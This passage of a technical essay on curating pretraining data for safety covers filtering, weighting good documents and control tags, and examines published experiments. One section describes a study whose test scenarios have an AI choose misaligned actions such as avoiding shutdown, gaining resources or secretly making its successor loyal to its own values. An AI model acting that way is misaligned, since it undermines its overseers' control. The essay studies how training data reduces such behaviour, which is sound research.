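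The advantage is less clear under heavier steering, which makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The clean model with strong steering and the 10% model with medium steering predicted ordinary text about equally well. On ToxiGen the 10% model was far less toxic, at 8.2 against 19.8, but on the other prompts it was slightly more toxic, at 14.3 against 13.3. In a separate test with 200 harmful requests, strong steering reduced the attack success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance.

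The scorer is another weak point. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that, after strong efforts to make a model less toxic, human raters often disagree with high automatic toxicity scores. Some of the remaining toxicity in the table may therefore be false alarms.

Still, DPO is an ordinary post-training method, and the gap after it is large on both sets of prompts. A developer who plans to release a model with no post-training has good reason to filter out abusive text, while one who plans to train it further might do better to leave some in. The right amount is unclear, because a corpus that is one-tenth 4chan probably contains far more abuse than an ordinary web crawl, and the models tested were small.

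### A small world in which harm has an exact definition

It is hard to say which documents in real text are harmful, so Li, Tang and colleagues invented MedSafetyWorld, where this is known exactly. It consists of made-up facts about drugs and their effects, which yield four kinds of statement. A forward statement goes from the drug to its effect, which can be safe ("drug A leads to lower blood pressure") or unsafe ("drug B leads to heart failure"). A reverse statement goes from the effect to the drug. "Lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A" is useful to a patient, and "heart failure can be caused by drug B" is useful to a poisoner.

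Only reverse statements about unsafe effects count as harmful. A forward statement about an unsafe effect is a side-effect warning, and people need those.

The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens under five treatments. One left the corpus untouched, for comparison. They attacked the finished models in two ways, during use and through harmless fine-tuning:

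| Treatment | Attack success during use | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite the harmful statements with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every mention of an unsafe effect | near 0% | near 0% |
| Remove the harmful statements and add regular safety labels to the text | 7.6% | 2.2% |

(The last treatment belongs with control tags.)

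The filter in the first row has perfect precision and recall, which no real filter has, yet the model still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of attacks. The model had learned that drug B leads to heart failure and, from the safe examples, how to work back from an effect to a drug. Combining the two gives the harmful answer. A better classifier would not have helped, because each document the model learned these from was harmless on its own.

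Removing all mentions of unsafe effects solved this, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Part of that drop comes from the test, because the legitimate questions include ones about side effects and this model had never read about any. If a third of the questions were about side effects, and the model got all of those wrong but did as well as before on the rest, it would score about 49%. It actually scored higher, so it may have lost only its knowledge of side effects. That is still a serious loss for anyone asking whether two drugs are safe together.

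Rewriting helped in SafeLM but did worse than removal here, probably because the rewritten statement still links the drug to the heart failure. A rewrite can fix harm that comes from how a text treats its subject, but if the fact itself is harmful, the rewrite has to drop the fact too.

### Whose writing a filter removes by mistake

The developers of C4 removed every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a sample of 100,000 documents that the list had excluded. Only about 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because a long document has more chances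 to contain a listed word.

Using a model that guesses a text's dialect, Dodge and colleagues estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Documents mentioning sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed documents containing the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

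Replacing the word list with a trained classifier doesn't necessarily help. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested methods for making an existing model less toxic that all relied on people's labels of toxic comments. One method made the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, 2.1 times higher on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 times higher on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The original model's perplexity was about three times higher on African American English than on White-aligned English, and another method, at full strength, raised that ratio to almost 400.

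Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because annotators who don't know a dialect often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the names of those groups as a sign of abuse. A pretraining filter trained on such labels would have the same problem. Welbl and colleagues likewise found that reducing toxicity made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects.

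These findings are old, but developers still use similar tools. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four pretraining filters, including C4's word list, on sentences from a recent web crawl. The word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people, and 61.4% of those mentioning women, compared with 47.3% for men. It flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans.

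Those percentages look worse than they are because the researchers calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The list would not remove 76.8% of everything written about transgender people. The 99.3% follows almost automatically from how the sentences were selected, since the audit's two trained classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of them and the other filters must have flagged the rest. Three separate moderation models, run on the same sentences, provide better evidence. Llama-Guard, for instance, flagged 38.1% of the transgender mentions and 21.5% of the cisgender ones.

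Two students also read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, which implies a precision of about 12%. That estimate rests on only two readers, and precision on a real corpus could be quite different because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. But the question was a good one, because the students had to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, which is the choice a removal filter makes, rather than rate its toxicity. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, such as how doctors examine warts.

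The same filters also missed 2,948 sentences that one moderation model flagged as toxic or demeaning. A word list can flag harmless text and still miss abuse written in polite language.

### When precision is worth more than recall

For conduct, both V and H favor precision in the cut-off formula. V, the value lost by removing a good document, is high when the filter removes much of a corpus's text in a particular dialect or on a particular subject, because the replacement text won't cover the same material. H is low if post-training can correct what the model learns from a few missed documents. If H is a quarter of V, the cut-off is 80%, compared with 2% for dangerous biology, so a developer should remove a document only when it is very likely to be bad. If H is negative, no document qualifies for removal.

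The starting rule for removal therefore works much better for changing how a model behaves than for changing what it knows. The definition should cover the worst cases and little else, and it should depend on how a document treats its subject. A survivor's account of abuse and a post encouraging abuse may share most of their vocabulary, but the filter should remove only the post.

It is unclear how much even a careful, narrow filter helps. SafeLM's ablation did not test such a filter, and the 4chan experiment varied the amount of abuse without separating the worst of it from the rest. The argument for precision rests mostly on the damage that wide filters do.

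### Image models point the other way

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found that filtering does make image generators safer. They trained the same model on sets of up to about 8 million images that differed in the share of unsafe ones, then gave it 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of which tried to draw out something unsafe:

| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images produced |
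|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The complete filter was the safest, and it had no measurable effect on image quality. The first few unsafe images had the largest effect. Raising their share of the training data from zero to 1.2% increased unsafe output by 4 points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% increased it by less than one point. This favors a filter with high recall, and a similar pattern appears when a developer removes knowledge.

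The difference may arise partly because a chatbot has to recognise a harmful request before it can decline it, whereas these image models only have to draw what the prompt describes. Being able to tell which pictures are unsafe doesn't help them do that.

The results also differed by category of harm. The output of nudity and sexual images closely followed the share of unsafe training images, but there was no clear relationship for hate or self-harm. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to have seen nudity to draw it well, while humiliation depends on how ordinary elements are combined in a scene. A model can assemble a humiliating scene from harmless parts, much as a language model can assemble an insult from harmless words.

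Even after complete filtering, the model produced a lot of unsafe output. Keeping only images that four classifiers all judged safe still left the rate at 13.6%. Fine-tuning the fully filtered model on entirely safe pictures undid much of the benefit, raising its rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the models trained on data that included unsafe images, but the gap between it and the 9.6% model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

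### Telling knowledge from conduct

The researchers who filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model found their success hard to reconcile with the results from SafeLM and 4chan. They suggest that how well filtering works depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so a filter can remove it. A tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any training data. They offer this as speculation, but it fits most of the evidence here, including the different results for nudity and hate in the image models.

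The 4chan result raises the worry that a model with no medical knowledge might be impossible to train to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their 1.8-billion-parameter models to decline health questions while answering ordinary requests. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused ordinary requests no more often than before.

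Their explanation is that this model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Recognising toxicity is harder, because a model trained on filtered text has seen all the toxic words, but not used in a toxic way. If so, a filtered model should also be bad at distinctions within the missing subject, and theirs did struggle to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer would have trouble making it refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

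When Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents, the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. This is one experiment on one subject, but a developer who removes documents should still check which requests the model refuses, even if the filter has clearly removed the targeted knowledge.

A practical way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether a model could produce the bad output without having read anything like it. Personal data calls for a recall-heavy filter because a model can't recite a stranger's home address it has never seen. Contempt calls for a precise filter, since a model can be contemptuous without having read any abusive posts. MedSafetyWorld falls in between, because the model could work out the harmful answer from harmless facts, but the only filter that stopped it also removed the warnings about side effects.

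Many safety scores mix the two kinds. The harmful documents that Maini and colleagues turned into refusals range from harassment to malware, but their scores all share one scale. A document about writing malware may deserve removal at a 20% chance of being bad and a rude one only at 80%, so a single cut-off can't suit both. Some developers seem to be moving toward separate filters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam language model's developers filtered sexual and other "not safe for work" content out of its pretraining corpus and scrubbed sensitive personal data. They plan to add detection tailored to individual harms.

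## Repeating or weighting good documents

Filtering only removes text, while upweighting makes good examples count for more, so upweighting depends on the high end of the score scale. A page of train times and a story about an honest clerk are equally safe to keep, but only the story might be worth repeating seven times in training.

### Three ways to give good text more weight

The simplest method is for the developer to pick a cut-off near the top of the scale and give the model several copies of every document above it. The order of documents above the cut-off has no effect, and neither do errors in scoring ordinary documents, as long as those documents stay below it. The score therefore mainly needs precision above the cut-off. High recall is optional, because a good document that falls below the cut-off still appears once.

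Repetition multiplies each mistake, though. Suppose a developer shows a model seven copies of the top 50,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000, and 10,000 of those 50,000 don't deserve to be repeated. Repetition raises their share of the documents the model reads from 1% to 5.4% (70,000 out of 1,300,000).

A finer method gives each band its own number of copies. *Olmo 3* does this with a curve. If x is a document's quality percentile within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the number of copies is zero below some point a, and above it:

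copies(x) = C (x − a)^p e^(λ(x − a))

The developers set a to 0.4, which drops the worst 40% of each topic, and allowed the best band at most seven copies. For each topic, they then searched for values of C, p and λ that gave the amount of text they wanted. As an example, take a topic from which a developer wants exactly as much text as it contains, and set λ to zero. Giving the top 5% seven copies then requires p to be about 3.95 and C about 62:

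| Quality percentile | Average copies | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 0 | 0% |
| 40–60 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| 60–80 | 0.65 | 13% |
| 80–90 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 90–95 | 4.9 | 24% |
| 95–100 | 7.0 | 35% |

The top fifth of documents supplies almost 87% of the text. The curve uses only the order of the scores within a topic, so if a judge scores everything about sport too high, sports pages don't get extra copies. But the best sports pages still get the most copies, even if none of them is much good.

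*K2-V2* (2025) weights documents in fixed bands based on how many duplicates the developers found. A document with two to five duplicates gets a weight of 3, and one with more than 1,000 gets a weight of 10. The developers used a few levels instead of the exact count because they consider duplication only an indirect sign of quality. Weighting by the exact count would give a page with 2,000 copies 400 times the weight of a page with five, which is far more than the likely difference in quality.

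The third method weights each document smoothly by exp(s/β), which Korbak and colleagues tested as reward-weighted regression. It has no bands, so the size of every score affects training.

### Smooth weights need equal steps

An error of d points in a document's score multiplies its weight by exp(d/β). If β is 1, a document that scores one point too high counts 2.7 times as much as it should. The factor is 7.4 if β is 0.5 and 1.6 if β is 2.

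A scoring error cancels out only if it is the same for every document. If a judge scored pages written like Wikipedia 0.77 points too high, the size of the error human annotators found in FineWeb-Edu's scores, and scored other pages correctly, the Wikipedia-like pages would get 2.2 times the weight they should at β = 1.

The steps on the scale also have to be equal, since moving from 1 to 2 multiplies the weight by the same factor as moving from 4 to 5. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, provide a rare check on this. They had GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents from 1 to 5, trained a small model to copy the ratings, and used it to score a large corpus. They then trained five language models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens of text with a single overall score, and averaged their results on ten benchmarks. The last column below shows what the weights would be if the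 scale followed those results, with the total gain stretched over the same four points:

| Score | Benchmark average | Weight at β = 1 | Weight if steps followed the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 43.4 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 44.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 47.9 | 20 | 35 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 55 | 55 |

Moving from training documents that score 1 to those that score 2 adds 5 benchmark points, while moving from 2 to 3 or from 4 to 5 adds 1.2. A smooth weighting would treat these steps as equal. Even the order of the top scores depends on what the developer wants, because the model trained on documents scoring 4 was slightly better at predicting ordinary text than the one trained on documents scoring 5, despite its lower benchmark result.

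One way to get more even steps is to have the judge compare documents in pairs. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak judge by current standards, to choose which of two texts was better on a criterion such as educational value. It then fitted scores so that document B beats document A with probability σ(s_B − s_A), where σ converts log-odds to a probability. A one-point gap anywhere on the scale therefore means that the judge picks the higher-scoring document 73% of the time. Pairwise judgments were also more accurate. On ten documents that the researchers had ranked by writing style, the judge's pairwise choices had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their ranking, compared with 0.61 when it rated each document from 1 to 10.

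Peng and colleagues considered this approach and rejected it. They could hardly tell apart the three documents that ranked highest for writing style, and they argue that documents of acceptable quality should simply be accepted. They have a point. Pairwise scores have a well-defined unit, based on the odds that a judge prefers one document to another, but equal odds don't imply equal differences in quality. If a judge consistently prefers texts with slightly tidier punctuation, those texts will score far above the rest. The developer therefore still has to check whether the scores measure anything worth weighting.

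### Why the highest scores overstate quality

A document can get a top score because it is excellent or because the judge overrated it. Choosing the highest-scoring documents selects for both, so on average these documents are worse than their scores indicate.

The size of this effect depends on the score's reliability, r, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between documents. If true quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, a document that scores z standard deviations above the mean has an expected true quality only r times z of those standard deviations above it.

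With r at 0.5, a document with a score of 3 has an expected true quality of 1.5. True quality varies less than the scores do, with a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71, so the document is still very good, at about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. But with β set to one standard deviation of the score, it gets a weight of exp(3), or about 20, while a weight based on its expected quality would be exp(1.5), or about 4.5.

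If reliability is the same everywhere, the developer can correct for it by choosing a gentler weighting, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. This no longer works if reliability varies by kind of document. Suppose it is 0.8 for essays and 0.3 for poems. An essay and a poem that both score 3 have expected qualities of 2.4 and 0.9, so the essay should count 4.5 times as much as the poem, but they get equal weight whatever the value of β.

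Real scores can fail more badly than this at the extremes. Minder and colleagues audited documents at the very top of a harm scale and found that only 2.7% were severe. A developer who repeats documents from the top of a scale for good conduct should expect some oddities there too. Wettig and colleagues found that some of the texts rated highest for educational value were about schools and universities but did not teach anything. A judge that makes this kind of mistake about values might give its highest score to a press release about a company's commitment to honesty.

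A second, different score helps keep poor documents out of the top ranks. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, ranked documents by a classifier's score and by number of duplicates, then used whichever rank was worse. A document could therefore reach the top undeservedly only if both ranks were too high.

### What experiments with quality scores found

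These experiments concern quality rather than values, and the researchers measured quality mostly with benchmark questions. The results show how upweighting behaves when the score is imperfect. But even if repeating textbooks teaches a model more chemistry, repeating stories about honest people won't necessarily make it more honest.

Wettig and colleagues selected 30 billion tokens from a corpus of 260 billion and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on them. They either took the top-rated documents or sampled documents with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ plays the role of β. No document could appear twice. Selecting documents uniformly at random gave a benchmark average of 44.9. With ratings for educational value, the top-rated documents and the weighted sample with τ = 2 both gave 46.7, about as good as training on 50% more random text. With ratings for the expertise a text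 requires, the top-rated documents gave 43.9, worse than random selection, and the weighted sample gave 46.0.

Training on the top-rated documents also made every model much worse at predicting ordinary text, while the weighted draws with τ = 2 made them slightly better at it. The researchers attribute this to the best-rated documents not covering enough of the variety in the corpus. A gentle weighting is also the right correction for an unreliable score. The researchers measured τ in standard deviations, so τ = 2 gives exactly the weights that a developer aiming for β = 1 should use when reliability is 0.5.

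Selecting by score also changes whose writing a model is trained on. In a separate test on personal and company web pages, Wettig and colleagues sampled a tenth of the pages, favoring those rated as requiring more expertise. The sample kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who described themselves as a "mommy". Such gaps were far larger when only the top-rated pages were taken. Fang and colleagues also warn that repeating data can amplify biases.

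Even when the right documents are chosen for repetition, a model learns less from a second pass over a document than from a new document of the same quality. Fang and colleagues trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 252 billion tokens of filtered web text. Its average benchmark score was 0.550 when all the text was new, and 0.489 when training made ten passes over a tenth as much text. Doubling weight decay, a training setting that discourages memorisation, raised the second score to 0.523. With that adjustment, ten passes over the best tenth of a corpus produced better results than one pass over the whole corpus.

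They also tested whether copies should depend on rank, using 7-billion-parameter models and 138 billion training tokens. One pool of text was far larger than the training budget, and the other held only about twice the budget and was full of duplicates:

| How copies were assigned | Large pool | Small pool |
|---|---|---|
| Best documents, as few copies of each as possible | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Best documents, four copies (large pool) or five (small pool) | 44.6 | 40.4 |
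| More copies for higher ranks, up to four or five | 46.0 | 41.2 |

Repeating good documents did not help when good text was plentiful. When it was scarce, setting each document's number of copies by its rank improved results by 0.8 points, which is too small a gain to support much of a theory.

*Olmo 3* reports a larger advantage for grading. It compares its curve with four flat filters that kept the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5% of documents and repeated them equally. The tests used billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens and measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts the right answers better. The curve scored 0.719 on code and 0.740 on maths, while the best flat filter for each scored 0.880 and 0.843. The curve depends only on the order of the documents, so this result supports a graded score but doesn't show that its steps must be equal.

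When a classifier is trained to tell a prized collection from the general web, a document can get a top score largely because it is unlike the web. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows that such classifiers mostly don't work by finding text that resembles the best examples. They rank a document by how common its kind of text is in the collection divided by how common it is on the web. Suppose one kind of text makes up 10% of the collection and 5% of the web, and another makes up 4% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 8, so the second kind ranks higher, although the first is more typical of the collection.

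The experiments fit this. As the researchers kept a smaller top fraction of documents, models usually did better on a science quiz but often got worse at predicting the prized collection. In another test, they built a prized collection large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the 1% of web text that a classifier rated closest to the collection reached 53.8%.

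The paper concludes that the main value of quality filtering is "removing bad data at scale", and it advises against keeping only a tiny subset of the best documents. That advice fits a little awkwardly with its own results, since accuracy on the quiz mostly continued to rise as the researchers kept less data. But the results in *DataMan* support the claim about removing bad data, since almost half of the total gain from score 1 to score 5 came from moving above score 1. For a developer interested in values, this is a warning that a score can improve a model even if no document in the score's top band is exemplary.

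### Adding documents in which AI systems behave well

Tice and colleagues come closest to testing upweighting for values, although they wrote their good examples instead of finding them with a score. They studied whether a model learns its behaviour from training text about AI systems.

They built a test of 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, with 2,671 based on articles, essays and podcasts and 1,503 based on a textbook.

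For each article question, other language models wrote thousands of documents, including news stories, research papers and plot summaries, in which an AI faces a similar situation. In one set the AI takes the aligned action and in the other the misaligned one. There were no such documents for the textbook questions. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of web and other text, adding one of the sets as about 1% of the total. They then counted how often each model chose the misaligned action:

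| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |
| Text about AI removed, aligned documents added | 4% | 4% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the paper's phrase "self-fulfilling misalignment" suggests. Every question has two answers, and the researchers tested both orders, so random guessing would score 50%. The ordinary model scored 45% and the misaligned documents moved that to about 51%, so both scores are close to chance. The misaligned documents made no difference on the textbook questions.

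The aligned documents still helped after post-training. All the models received the same training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on aligned documents did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to correct, much as in the 4chan experiment.

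Adding aligned documents only near the end of training gave most of the benefit. Post-trained models chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when the documents appeared throughout training, and 15.2% when about a tenth as many appeared only in the last 1%. Adding them throughout reduced average performance on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45%, and adding them late reduced it to 47%. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of that loss could be due to chance.

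One explanation for the lasting effect is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues (2026), which Minder and colleagues discuss. On this account, pretraining teaches a model many characters, and post-training picks one and refines it into the assistant. Good documents about AI would then improve the characters that post-training can pick from.

The main objection is that the test closely resembles the added documents. For each article question, the model had been trained on an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation does the right thing, so its score there partly measures memory. The textbook questions are better evidence, but Claude wrote those too, in the same format and on the same concerns. A model could do well on both sets by learning that the cautious answer is the right one in a dilemma about AI risk.

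Another experiment strengthens this objection. The researchers added fiction instead, including classic novels rewritten with a kind AI companion, and it worked much less well. They acknowledge that this may be mainly because the main documents were similar to the test. They also suggest that stories are mostly plot and scenery, so the model reads less about how an AI should behave. Both explanations could be true, and this experiment can't separate them.

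The effect was also fairly narrow. The aligned documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and callousness on a personality test but barely changed broader traits such as agreeableness. They did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave badly in general.

None of this tests a document score, because the researchers specified what each added document should show. A developer who scores web pages and repeats the best ones will make mistakes that the researchers avoided, and may find few pages worth repeating. If each document can appear at most seven times, a kind of document has to make up about 0.14% of a corpus to reach 1% of the training text. If careful accounts of AI systems resisting temptation are rarer than that, the developer will have to write some.

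### A neutral point and a top that means something

A document can be harmless without being a good example, which may be why removing text about AI had less effect than adding aligned documents. Many safety rubrics don't capture this difference because they run from "harmful" to "harmless", so train times, tax forms and knitting patterns all get the best possible score. A developer who repeats the top-scoring documents will mostly be repeating texts like these.

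A score for upweighting needs a neutral point in the middle for documents that have nothing to do with the values in question. Zero is convenient because exp(0) is 1, so neutral documents count once. If the scale runs from −2 to +2 and β is 1, the worst documents get a weight of 0.14 and the best get 7.4, close to the limit of seven copies in *Olmo 3*.

Small errors in scoring neutral documents can do more damage than errors in scoring the best ones, because most of a corpus is neutral. Suppose 950,000 documents out of a million are neutral and 10,000 deserve +2. After weighting, those 10,000 count as 73,900 documents. If the judge wrongly gives +1 to 5% of the neutral documents, their extra weight is equivalent to adding 81,600 documents, so the weighting promotes more irrelevant text than good text. The rubric therefore has to make clear that polite, well-written or wholesome text about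 something else scores zero.

The top score also needs a specific definition. The documents that Tice and colleagues used suggest one, since the AI in them often considers the misaligned action and explains why it chose otherwise. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which applies the approach to compassion for animals, includes some similar examples, in which the question has a plausible answer that shows no compassion but the reply gives a compassionate one. A rubric could reserve +2 for texts in which someone has a real opportunity to act badly, acts well, and gives reasons that a reader could apply elsewhere. A text that only advocates kindness, such as a sermon, might get +1.

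The neutral point isn't necessarily the middle of the scale. In DataMan, the model trained on documents that scored 3 out of 5 did slightly worse than one trained on random text, 44.6 against 44.9, because most of the corpus scored 4 or 5. A developer who took 3 as the neutral point would have upweighted most of the corpus.

### Testing the score by band and by subject

The standard test of calibration is a reliability diagram. The developer samples documents at random from each score band, as in the audit of a filter. But here careful readers score the documents with the same rubric the machine used, without seeing its scores. The diagram plots the readers' average for each band against the machine's average. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

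The developer has to sample test documents by the machine's score, because that score sets the weights. If the developer instead starts with documents that readers love, checking their scores will show whether the machine misses good documents, but not whether its top scores are inflated.

When weights vary smoothly with the score, the line's slope matters more than its height. A line parallel to the diagonal but half a point below it is harmless because the error cancels out. If the line flattens towards the right, the top scores overstate quality. A developer who only repeats the top band can ignore most of the diagram and check what share of that band deserves repeating.

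A single diagram for the whole corpus can hide large errors. In this invented example, readers scored equal numbers of stories and press releases, on the scale from −2 to +2:

| Machine's score | Readers' average, both kinds | Stories | Press releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The combined column looks fine up to a score of 1 and too low at 2, as expected from an unreliable score. But a story and a press release that both score 1 get the same weight, even though the story should count 2.7 times as much at β = 1. The developer needs a separate diagram for each major subject, and probably for each language and writing style.

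This takes a lot of reading. If the readers' scores within a band have a standard deviation of one point, a sample of 50 documents gives an average with a standard error of about 0.14, and therefore an error of about 15% in the weight. Sampling 50 documents per band for five bands in each of 24 subjects, the number of topics in *Olmo 3*, means reading 6,000 documents. A few readers could do this in several weeks. A sample of 12 per band would double the error, which may be good enough for subjects that make up little of the corpus.

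The developer can also use the diagram to correct the scores, by replacing each machine score with the readers' average for that band and subject and then calculating the weights from the new scores. This corrects both uneven steps and inflated top scores, because the readers' average already includes the effect of errors that happened to raise the machine's scores. In the example, a press release with a machine score of 2 gets a new score of 0.9, and its weight falls from 7.4 to 2.5.

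Readers can share a judge's blind spots, so a developer with spare compute should also train a small model on each band and measure its behaviour, as Peng and colleagues did. When measuring values, the developer should include situations unlike any in the upweighted documents. If behaviour improves from the lowest band to the neutral one and then stays flat, the score is good enough for removing bad text, but the developer has no reason to repeat its top band.

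## Labelling good and bad text with control tags

With control tags, a model trains on every document as usual and learns from the tags which kind of text to imitate, whereas removing or repeating a document changes how often the model trains on it. A developer can keep an abusive forum in the corpus, along with whatever the model can learn from it about recognising abuse, and still prompt the finished model for civil text.

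### Conditional training step by step

The idea comes from controllable generation, where researchers wanted to choose the style of a model's output. Castillo, Liu and colleagues trace it to at least 2017 in *Steerable by Design* (2026). One early large-scale example was CTRL, a 2019 language model. Its developers started each training text with a code, such as its web address or the Reddit forum it came from, and users could then pick a code to get text in that style.

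Korbak and colleagues used a score instead of a source. Their version of conditional training has four steps:

1. Split each document into sentences, or into lines if it is computer code, and score each one.
2. Put a good token in front of every sentence that reaches the cut-off, and a bad token in front of the rest.
3. Train on everything in the ordinary way, so that the model learns to predict the tokens as well as the text.
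4. To generate text, start with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero throughout.

Blocking the bad token is necessary because the model also predicts tags. Otherwise, it might generate a bad token in the middle of an angry exchange and continue with text to match. For toxic language and personal data, Korbak and colleagues also blocked the good token, so only the start of the text had a tag. For code, they let the model generate a good token before each line and deleted these tokens afterwards.

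They also left a random 1% of sentences untagged. This brought the model's predictions slightly closer to those of the much larger GPT-3 and had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. They guess that ordinary text, which has no tags, is unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged sentences.

Tagging sentences worked much better than tagging whole documents, probably in part because a document can contain an insult followed by a civil reply. With sentence tags, the model can learn to write a good sentence after a bad one, which it has to do when a user is rude. Tags may not need to cover the whole corpus, since Google's PaLM 2 later got good results on toxicity with tags on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

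### How wrong labels reach the output

Let b be the base rate, r the classifier's recall on bad text, and f its false-positive rate. A share b(1 − r) of all text is bad text that the classifier missed and tagged good. A share (1 − b)(1 − f) is harmless text that it correctly tagged good. The contamination of text tagged good is therefore:

b(1 − r) / (b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

A filter with the same cut-off would keep exactly this text, so the filtered corpus has the same contamination, about 0.03% with the loose filter on a million documents.

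Filtering and tagging also produce matching output, at least in an ideal case. Training pushes a model to reproduce the distribution of its training text, including the distribution of text that follows a particular tag. With document tags, a perfect model given the good token would write text distributed exactly like the filtered corpus, so its output would be no cleaner than with filtering. But tagging also lets the model learn from the text that filtering removes, including facts, vocabulary and some idea of what abuse looks like. Real models fall short of this ideal because one network handles both kinds of text, and habits learned from one can affect how it writes the other.

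The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that a text tagged good is actually bad are:

b / (1 − b) × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

The tag multiplies the original odds by (1 − r)/(1 − f), whatever they were. This matters because the base rate varies with context. In the invented example below, 1% of all sentences are bad, but in a heated argument half of them are. The classifier makes errors at the same rates in both places:

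| | Few sentences tagged bad | Middle cut-off | Few sentences tagged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 95% | 99.9% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 10% | 90% |
| Share of all sentences tagged bad | 1.2% | 10.9% | 90.1% |
| Bad share of sentences tagged good | 0.30% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| The same, in a heated argument | 23% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Harmless share of sentences tagged bad | 41% | 91% | 99% |

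With the first cut-off, average contamination is only 0.3%, but in contexts where bad text is likely, almost a quarter of the model's sentences would be bad. Someone who wants to provoke the model will choose those contexts, which may be part of the reason why hostile prompts still exposed weaknesses in the models that Korbak and colleagues trained.

The bottom row shows that the bad tag loses its meaning when the good tag is kept clean. For toxic language, Korbak and colleagues used a setup close to the right-hand column. Their cut-off was a toxicity probability of 0.00056, and only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token. The bad token therefore meant little more than "not among the cleanest", yet the method still cut toxic output by about a factor of ten.

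If a developer only ever generates text after the good token, the text tagged good has to be free of harmful material. Tagging harmless text as bad mainly makes the model's output somewhat less varied, so the starting rule that tagging needs accurate labels on bad text is mostly wrong for this developer. The accuracy of the bad tag starts to matter when a developer uses it for something, such as detecting harm.

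### When a tag marks a subject instead of a fault

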